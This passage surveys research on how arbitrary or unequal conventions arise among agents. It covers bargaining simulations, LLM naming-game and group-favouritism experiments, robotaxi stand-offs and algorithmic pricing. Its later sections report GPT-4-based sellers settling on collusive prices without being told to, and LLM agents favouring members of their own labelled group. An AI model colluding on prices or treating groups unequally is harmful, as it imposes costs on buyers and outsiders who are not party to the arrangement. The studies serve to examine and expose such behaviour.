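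However, equal splits may take too long to emerge to matter. In some runs, Axtell and colleagues found that the population split into agents demanding 70 and agents demanding 30, who often clashed. The average share was only about a quarter of the total, half of what equal splits would give. An agent that has never met a demand for 50 has no reason to make one, because it expects 50 and 70 to succeed only against agents demanding 30, and 70 yields more. A population of ten agents with a memory of 13 meetings took over 100,000 periods on average to move from this state to equal splits. With a memory of 18, it took about a million.

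In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms made a related argument that fairness can evolve. Each of his agents has a fixed demand and doesn't reason about its opponent. Demands that earn more than average become more common. Equal division often wins, and it does better still if agents tend to meet others who make the same demand, as relatives or neighbours might.

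In the 30/50/70 game, suppose 4/7 of the population always demands 70 and the rest always demands 30, so that everyone averages 30. A newcomer that demands 50 succeeds only against the 3/7 who demand 30, so it averages about 21.4 and does not spread. Suppose instead that every agent has an extra chance e of meeting its own kind. Once the shares demanding 30 and 70 have adjusted so that both groups average 30 again, the newcomer averages about 21.4 + 50e, which exceeds 30 when e is above about 17%. The extra meetings help agents that demand 50 because they get 50 from each other, while agents that demand 70 get nothing from each other.

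This advantage disappears when two groups use an unequal custom with each other. The agents that demand 70 are then all in one group, so they never face each other in meetings between the groups.

### Tags that mean nothing

Axtell and colleagues next gave every agent a visible tag, "light" or "dark". The tag had no effect on an agent's abilities or payoffs, but agents kept separate memories of how light and dark opponents had behaved. There were 50 agents of each type, each with a memory of 20 meetings and a 20% chance of making a random demand. Different random starts led to very different societies within 150 to 260 periods.

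| Among dark agents | Among light agents | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits | Equal splits | Equal splits |
| Equal splits | Frequent conflict | Equal splits |
| Equal splits | Equal splits | Dark agents get 70, light agents get 30 |
| Equal splits | Frequent conflict | Dark agents dominate |

The custom in the third row is arbitrary, like the alphabetical rule in the corridor, and it fails the tests of equal payoffs and equal turns.

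Equal splits between groups are still stochastically stable in this version. But even with ten agents of each type and a memory of ten meetings, escapes from an unequal society were so rare that the researchers did not try to measure how long they took. A light agent that demands 50 gets nothing until enough other light agents have done the same. With a memory of 20, a dark agent needs to remember at least six such demands before it has reason to lower its own.

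The two groups in these simulations were the same size. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that a smaller group can end up disadvantaged because of its size alone, even if no one is prejudiced. If 90 majority agents and ten minority agents meet at random, about 91% of a minority agent's meetings are with the majority, while only about 10% of a majority agent's are with the minority. Minority agents therefore learn how to deal with the other group about nine times as fast.

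Learning faster can be a disadvantage. Suppose half of all early demands between the groups are for 70, a quarter for 50 and a quarter for 30. The best reply is then to demand 30, which earns 30 on average, while demanding 50 earns 25 and demanding 70 earns 17.5. Minority agents learn this first and start demanding 30. By the time majority agents have learned much about the minority, they mostly remember low demands, so their best reply is 70.

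Different starting conditions can reverse the result. If 70% of early demands are for 30 and the rest are split evenly between 50 and 70, demanding 70 yields 49 on average and demanding 50 yields 42.5. The minority then learns to demand 70 before the majority does. Group size affects who adapts first, but the early demands determine whether adapting first helps.

Real bargaining customs also vary between similar communities. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites Young's account of sharecropping contracts in over 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone in a village divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholding sizes. This pattern is what we would expect if local history selects the custom, but it doesn't show which villages had fair terms.

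### How language models agree on a word

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed with the *naming game* that populations of language models can also form conventions. In the standard version, the computer repeatedly draws two agents at random from a population of 24, and each chooses one of ten letters. Each agent gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't.

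The prompt shows an agent its last five interactions and instructs it to maximise its points. The prompt describes a game with one other player and does not mention a population. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for every choice, so agents could not coordinate by picking the first one.

Populations of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, all converged on a single letter. All except Llama 2, the oldest, did so within 15 rounds of play across the population. Llama 3 populations also converged with 200 agents, or when they could use all 26 letters. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that converged did so two to 28 times as fast as the simple rule-following agents in a simulation called the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions.

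### A bias that no single agent shows

Every letter has the same payoff, so we might expect each to become the convention about equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this by giving populations only two letters, Q and M, and comparing agents' first choices with the final convention.

| Model | Agents choosing M first | Populations settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
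| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the models showed a significant preference at first, but the Llama populations clearly favoured M. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. Llama 3.1 agents repeated their choice 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. They did this nearly equally for both letters, but they favored M after two mismatches. Agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This makes M slightly more common, so more pairs match on M and then keep using it.

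A test of each agent's first choice would miss this bias. It is harmless when both letters have the same payoff, but in a game like the corridor, a similar bias could favour the same side every time. Flint Ashery and colleagues left unequal payoffs to future research.

### Committed minorities

The researchers also tested whether a few agents could overturn an established convention. They started each population with every agent using one letter, then added agents that always chose the other.

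| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. The models' thresholds vary much more and depend on which letter the population starts with. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations abandoned M only when the committed agents were a majority. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, six committed agents in a population of 24 replaced the convention completely after 162 interactions. Because the committed agents never switched, every mismatch with them gave another agent a reason to change.

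The same tactic could in principle change an unfair custom. In the 30/50/70 game, if more than 2/7 of the light agents always demanded 50, the dark agents would eventually do best to demand 50 too. Until then, the committed agents would get nothing from dark agents, instead of 30. A committed minority could also make a fair custom unfair. If more than 40% of one group always demanded 70, the other group would do best to demand 30. These thresholds follow from the simple model, and populations of language models might behave differently.

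### Larger populations are more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, examines how the number of agents affects the outcome. The researchers used Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive.

Running thousands of language models would have been very expensive, so the researchers extracted the probability that a model would choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions. They then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities, and checked that the results closely matched games between actual models.

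Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that individual agents already had, but it could also create a preference where they had none or reverse an existing one. For example, a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Different models could also settle on opposite words. Individual agents of Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly the same initial leanings between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

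The outcome became more predictable as populations grew. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no clear initial preference, but large populations nearly always settled on "African".

| Number of GPT-4o agents | Probability of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small population, but in a large one they average out, leaving whatever bias the agents' responses share. Majority voting has a similar effect. If every voter has a 51% chance of choosing one option, that option wins about 51.5% of elections with three voters and about 98% of elections with 10,001. The naming game is more complicated because the agents' preferences change as they interact. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on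 the model and the words.

Anagnou and Salge argue that above this size the result is no longer a norm, because repeated runs from the same conditions can't produce different conventions. The convention is still arbitrary in the sense used here, since the other word would give the agents the same payoff, but it no longer depends on chance.

These studies test arbitrariness and bias but not unequal shares, because both agents always get the same payoff, whichever word they use. "White" and "African" have social meanings, but the game attaches no advantage to either. Each population also contained copies of only one model, so the results are closer to self-play than to cross-play. Agents from a Qwen population that uses "her" would at first fail to match agents from a GPT-4o population that uses "his", and it is unclear which word a mixed population would choose.

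### Do the models just recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the original experiment showed conventions emerging spontaneously. They object first that the simulation code makes agents keep the last word they matched on, so repeated success is almost automatic. Their main objection is that the models' training data probably includes research on coordination games, so the models may be reproducing published results, a problem known as *data leakage*.

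To test this, they described the game to 14 models and asked each one ten times whether it resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that play would converge on a single convention.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers point out that the models seemed to be describing a game between two players. When the researchers asked several models whether they faced one player or a population, every response was one player. Advice for two players doesn't explain agreement across a population, because if every agent kept the first word that worked, different pairs would settle on different words and the population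 would never agree.

They also argue that a model cannot work out which letter should win from knowing the game, because every letter has the same payoff. An agent that simply followed the textbook advice would stick to an established convention, so a committed minority should not be able to overturn it.

The reply is persuasive about collective bias and committed minorities, because recognition of the game doesn't explain either. It is less persuasive about spontaneity, since a model that has learned to repeat successful choices already has much of what it needs to form a convention. The 2026 simulations help answer the objection about the code, because their agents remember their last five interactions and can still choose either word after a match, yet populations usually converge and show collective bias.

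Training data could still influence the result without the models recognising the game. Flint and colleagues suggest that individual preferences for particular words may reflect patterns in that data. Separately, Anagnou and Salge are concerned that the researchers told the agents to maximise points and rewarded them for matching. The experiments show that language models can sustain a convention under those instructions, but provide little evidence about which conventions the models would form without them.

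Leakage is a greater problem in games with a well-known human result. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), simulated people based on language models offered an average of 41 out of 100 in a single-round ultimatum game, within the 40 to 50 range common in human experiments. But when Flint Ashery and colleagues informally asked models about this game in early 2024, most cited existing research as the basis for their choices. The offers may therefore reflect what the models had already learned about human fairness, and they do not show a population developing a fair custom.

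### Group tags and unequal treatment

Language models also respond to meaningless group labels. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models were less likely to follow a majority from another group, even when the groups were called only "Blue" and "Green". *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports games in which some agents could see labels naming each other's model family. Factions formed in all 24 experiments with labels, even when the labels were false, and in none of the 12 without them. The labels also made the games slower and less successful. These results concern coordination and do not show whether one group gained more than another.

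In the basic experiment of *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) split eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in single decisions where the agents could also keep points for themselves.

The label alone had a large effect when agents could not keep any points themselves. Among the twelve models with a strong effect, agents gave their own group a median of about six more points than the other group. When agents could keep the points, this gap fell to about two. Their shared history then mattered more, increasing favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. The effect extended to strangers with the same label.

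Chen replaced that history with invented records to test what the agents were learning from it. The table shows how many more points agents gave to a member of their own group than to a member of the other group after seeing each record.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split equally | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
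| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do, even when that meant favouring the other group. This is evidence against a simple form of data leakage, because a model repeating textbook findings about group loyalty would not favour the other group. Claude Opus 5.5 was a partial exception, because it copied generosity towards the other group but showed little favouritism towards its own.

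GPT-6 Astra split points equally in 590 of 592 decisions after playing with other agents, but it showed strong favouritism after seeing an invented record of favouritism. In the live games, it had started with equal splits, so the history of play gave it no reason to change. Its fairness depended partly on playing with copies of itself.

In Chen's experiment, as in the model by Axtell and colleagues, past behaviour makes a meaningless tag affect how agents treat strangers. But agents in the older model demanded a larger or smaller share because that was their best reply. In Chen's test decisions, recipients could not refuse or make competing demands, so an agent gained nothing by favouring its own group. The experiment shows that tags can lead to unequal treatment, but not that an unequal custom would survive bargaining. No study seems to have given populations of language models both group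 tags and a game like 30/50/70.

The size of the effect also depended on how the prompt was worded. A plain-prose version removed the effect of history for GPT-4.1 mini. Chen makes the strongest claim only for the nine models whose results held across all wordings.

In another version, three groups started with very different amounts of wealth, which every agent could see. With eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, the poorest group gained more than the richest over the ten rounds. Rich agents also favoured their own group less than poor agents did. When Chen hid the amounts, agents stopped redistributing wealth and favoured their own groups more. With GPT-4.1 mini, the gap rose from 4.0 to 6.7 points.

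## Deployed systems: traffic and pricing

Driverless taxis and pricing software already interact with partners that their makers did not choose. Most of the evidence about these systems comes from news reports, crash records and prices. This evidence can show whether the systems coordinated, but rarely who gained or who had to wait.

### Passing a parked van

Suppose a parked van blocks one lane of a two-way street. A driver must move into the opposite lane to get past, but another car is coming the other way. If both go, they may collide, and if both wait, neither gets through. In *Negotiating the traffic*, Chater, Misyak and colleagues (2019) describe this as a game of Chicken in which exactly one driver should give way. Two drivers whose lanes merge into one face the same problem.

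A natural rule gives priority to the driver who stays in lane, here C. But if C is moving slowly, A may have time to get past the van, unless C speeds up. C's signals can be ambiguous too. If C indicates a turn into a side road next to the van, C is claiming the stretch of road that A needs. If there is a driveway before the van, the same signal can mean that C will turn off first and leave the road clear. Flashing headlights can mean "go ahead" or "I'm coming", depending on local custom and on whether C slows down.

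Chater and colleagues argue against two obvious designs. A car that only predicts C's path gets caught in the same circular reasoning as Schelling's couple, and one that follows a list of rules would need a rule for every variation in roads, speeds and signals. They propose virtual bargaining instead, though they accept that team reasoning or other methods might also work. People do much of this coordination through eye contact, small movements and timing, as Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) notes for roundabouts.

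The article makes an argument and reports no experiments. It suggests that slow progress on this kind of negotiation could hold back driverless cars as a whole. That now looks too strong, since Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver by late 2025.

Chater and colleagues also doubt that a car can hand hard cases to a person, because recognising a hard case may take the same skill as solving it. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, but this works badly when many ask at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo told a hearing that a surge in requests for help had slowed its responses.

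### Cars that block each other

In October 2026, driverless taxis from three companies met on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an item on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the account of the person who filmed them. The Waymo kept edging forward. Tesla's Cybercab tried reversing to make room, but after several moves back and forth, neither it nor Amazon's Zoox could get through. Cars from different companies had no way to exchange messages.

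This is cross-play on a public road. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, mentions earlier stand-offs between two cars and suggests that they happen because the companies trained their cars to deal with human drivers, and the cars now meet each other. In the 2024 video of two Waymos described earlier, both cars hesitated, while in Austin at least one car kept advancing. Making all the cars more cautious or more assertive can't solve the problem, because they need to behave differently from each other. Hayler and colleagues built their narrow-corridor test to isolate this kind of tie.

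Sharing software doesn't guarantee success either. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn, as the company confirmed in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The third, coming the other way, appeared to stop when it sensed them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). The collision makes this a poor test of how Waymos settle who goes first. In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos, according to Alvarez's *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (2026). That case is also a poor test because the jam began with a driving error.

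The San Francisco video drew more than three million views, and videos are unlikely to spread that widely unless people find them funny. We can't use such clips to estimate how often stand-offs happen without knowing how many narrow streets the cars passed through without trouble.

### Does a car that always yields get exploited?

A driver who knows that the other car always waits does best to go first every time. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) credits Millard-Ball with this argument and with predicting that exploitation of such cars will become widespread as they become more common.

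In a single meeting with the corridor's payoffs, the yielding car still does better than in the mixed equilibrium. The real difficulty comes when there is always another person about to cross. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and the car moves only when it has a gap of τ seconds. Its average wait is

(e^(λτ) − λτ − 1)/λ.

With one pedestrian every two seconds and a required gap of eight seconds, the car waits 99 seconds on average. If it accepts a gap of four seconds, it waits about 9 seconds. On a busy street, a modest change in caution can therefore greatly change the wait. Pedestrians who learn that the car will stop for them also have less reason to leave a gap.

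There is some evidence that people take advantage of cautious driverless cars. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, which *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* reviews, people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with a driverless car, which the researchers attributed to its defensive driving. Two other studies in the review also found that drivers follow driverless cars more closely, though this may be because a smooth, predictable car is easier to follow. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, a driving simulator study, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people responded differently to cars that yielded, refused to yield or reacted to them. One woman in Austin says she goes first at stop signs whenever the other car is a Waymo, even when she doesn't have the right of way (InsideEVs, *Austin Woman Says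 She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*).

A car can discourage people from going first only if doing so carries some risk for them. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a model in which the car makes a credible threat of either a very small chance of a collision or a larger chance of coming uncomfortably close. The threat works if the probability of the harm times its severity exceeds what the pedestrian gains by going first. In the first trial of this approach with a real vehicle and human subjects, the model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well under restricted, safe conditions. They seemed to avoid intrusions into their personal space as well as collisions. This is encouraging, because a car that relied only on the threat of collisions would occasionally have to hit someone for the threat to be genuine.

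Waymo has already made its cars less deferential. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Waymo manager Chris Ludwick, who says the company wants them to be "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One regular passenger, who had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car, now takes them downtown. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. The change moved some of the gain from people outside the car to people inside it, but nobody in the article measured how much.

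### Who pays for caution

Waymo's crash figures give little sign that yielding, which could lead a car to stop unexpectedly, has made rear-end collisions more common overall. *Rise of the machines* found that other vehicles hit driverless Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers in the same areas and years. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 48 of the 78 serious Waymo crashes reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 were hits from behind. Of those 48, 24 happened while the Waymo was at a stop sign or stoplight, where any driver should stop, and only six while it was yielding to someone.

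Delay is harder to count, and much of it falls on people who had no part in the encounter. The Autopian's *Waymo report suggests automated vehicles are better at avoiding crashes than humans* describes a driver stuck at a green light behind a Waymo that would not move while people walked in front of it. The driver had no say in a wait that saved the pedestrians a few seconds. Residents could not leave their street during the San Francisco stand-off.

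A blocked road is more serious when an emergency vehicle needs it. In March 2026, a stationary Waymo briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Officials told Axios, in *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), that a police officer quickly moved the car and that care was not significantly affected. During the San Francisco power cut, stalled Waymos delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Those cars stalled because they lacked remote help, not because two of them could not agree, but a deadlock between cars would harm outsiders just as much.

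A fair accounting would compare the time that passengers, other drivers and pedestrians each lose. City supervisors asked Waymo how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic during the power cut, and the company declined to say.

### Prices that suit the sellers

The usual worry in traffic is that two systems will fail to coordinate, but in pricing it is that competing sellers will coordinate through *tacit collusion*, keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. When the same firms compete repeatedly, tacit collusion is a problem of equilibrium selection.

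Suppose two firms have no production costs, and the number of units each sells equals 21 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 14, which earns each of them 196. They would earn the most together if both charged 21, for 220.5 each. A firm that undercuts a price of 21 does best by charging 15.75, which earns it about 248 that round. If its rival then charges 14 in every later round, undercutting is profitable only if the firm values profit in the next round at less than about 53% of profit in the current one. More patient firms can sustain 21 as an equilibrium. Charging 14 in every round is also an equilibrium, which customers prefer, and so are many price paths in between.

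### Setting prices and setting quantities

*Collusion in Bertrand vs. Cournot Competition* (Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater, 2017) shows that virtual bargaining can produce some collusion even in a single round, with no later punishment. Each firm judges an agreement by the lowest payoff it could get, whether its rival keeps the agreement or breaks it.

In *Bertrand competition*, firms choose prices, and a rival's best reply to a higher price is to raise its own price by a smaller amount. A firm that sticks to a slightly higher price so has some protection. In the example, the rival's best reply to a price p is 10.5 + p/4. If the rival responds this way, a firm that charges p earns (26.25 − 0.875p)p, which is highest at p = 15, the price that virtual bargaining selects.

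| Both charge | Each sells | Each earns | Each earns if only the rival deviates | Buyers' total loss compared with 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, Nash equilibrium | 14 | 196 | 196 | 0 |
| 15, virtual bargain | 13.5 | 202.5 | 196.9 | 27.5 |
| 21, highest joint profit | 10.5 | 220.5 | 165.4 | 171.5 |

At a price of 15, even a firm whose rival undercuts it does slightly better than in the Nash equilibrium. At 21 it would do much worse, so the firms stop well short of full collusion. The virtual bargain gives each firm the same gain, 6.5, so it passes the test of equal payoffs if we count only the firms. But buyers lose more than twice what the two firms gain together, counting both what they overpay and the value of the purchases they give up (last column).

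How far the firms can raise prices above the Nash price depends on how closely they compete. If a rival's price affected a firm's sales only a tenth as much as the firm's own price did, the virtual bargain would be 0.25% above the Nash price. If it affected them nine-tenths as much, the virtual bargain would be 34% above.

In *Cournot competition*, firms choose quantities rather than prices. A firm that wants a higher price has to produce less, and its rival's best reply is to produce more. In the same market, each firm produces 12.6 units at the Nash equilibrium and earns about 212. If both cut production to 11.6, each would earn 218. But if one cuts and the other makes its best reply of 12.85, the firm that cut earns only 208. Its worst payoff has fallen, so the agreement is not feasible. Melkonyan and colleagues prove that with equal bargaining power, the virtual bargain in this kind of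 market is the Nash equilibrium.

The absence of collusion does not guarantee buyers a low price. The Nash equilibrium price in the quantity game is 16.8, higher than the collusive price of 15 in the price game. "No collusion" means only that the firms earn no more than they would at the equilibrium of their own game.

The *Traveller's Dilemma* shows the opposite extreme. Two players each name a sum from $1 to $100. Both receive the lower sum, and the player who named more pays $2 to the other. Undercutting the other player by a dollar always earns more than matching them, so the Nash equilibrium is $1 each. But a player who names $100 still gets $97 if the other makes the best reply, $99, so virtual bargainers both name $100.

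The theory fits a pattern that Melkonyan and colleagues cite from laboratory markets, where people depart from Nash equilibrium more when they set prices than when they set quantities. The researchers did not test the theory on real firms or pricing software. It does suggest why this kind of collusion is hard to prosecute, since authorities typically need evidence that the firms discussed prices, and virtual bargainers collude without discussing them.

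### Petrol stations and language-model sellers

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had no list of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software, but not if only one had. Software that only judged demand better should have helped a lone adopter too, so the pattern points towards weaker competition. It doesn't show whether the programs learned to punish undercutting or kept prices high for some other reason. The higher margins do show that stations gained at drivers' expense.

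Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, so a seller could cause collusion unintentionally through its choice of prompt. GPT-4 is an old model, so the experiment is better evidence that such collusion can happen than of how current models would set prices.

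### Who is counted in the bargain

*How could we make a social robot?* describes the "we" in virtual bargaining as the participants in a social interaction. Buyers take part in a market, but the pricing model simulates an agreement only among firms. The driver behind a yielding Waymo is similarly left out. Suppose two cars choose (5,5) over (10,1), and their choice delays an ambulance. The Nash product of (5,5) is still 25, because the calculation doesn't include the patient's loss.

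We can see how much this matters by giving buyers a place in the pricing example. Suppose the parties could make a binding agreement on one price for both products, with no sales if they failed to agree. The Nash product then selects these prices:

| Who bargains | Price |
|---|---|
| The two firms | 21 |
| The two firms and one representative of all buyers | 14 |
| The two firms and two representatives, each for half the buyers | 10.5 |

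The price of 14 matches the competitive price only by coincidence. The costs, demand and formula are the same in every row, yet the price halves between the first and the last. Nash's formula treats the bargainers symmetrically, but somebody first has to decide who the bargainers are, including whether a thousand customers count as one party or many.
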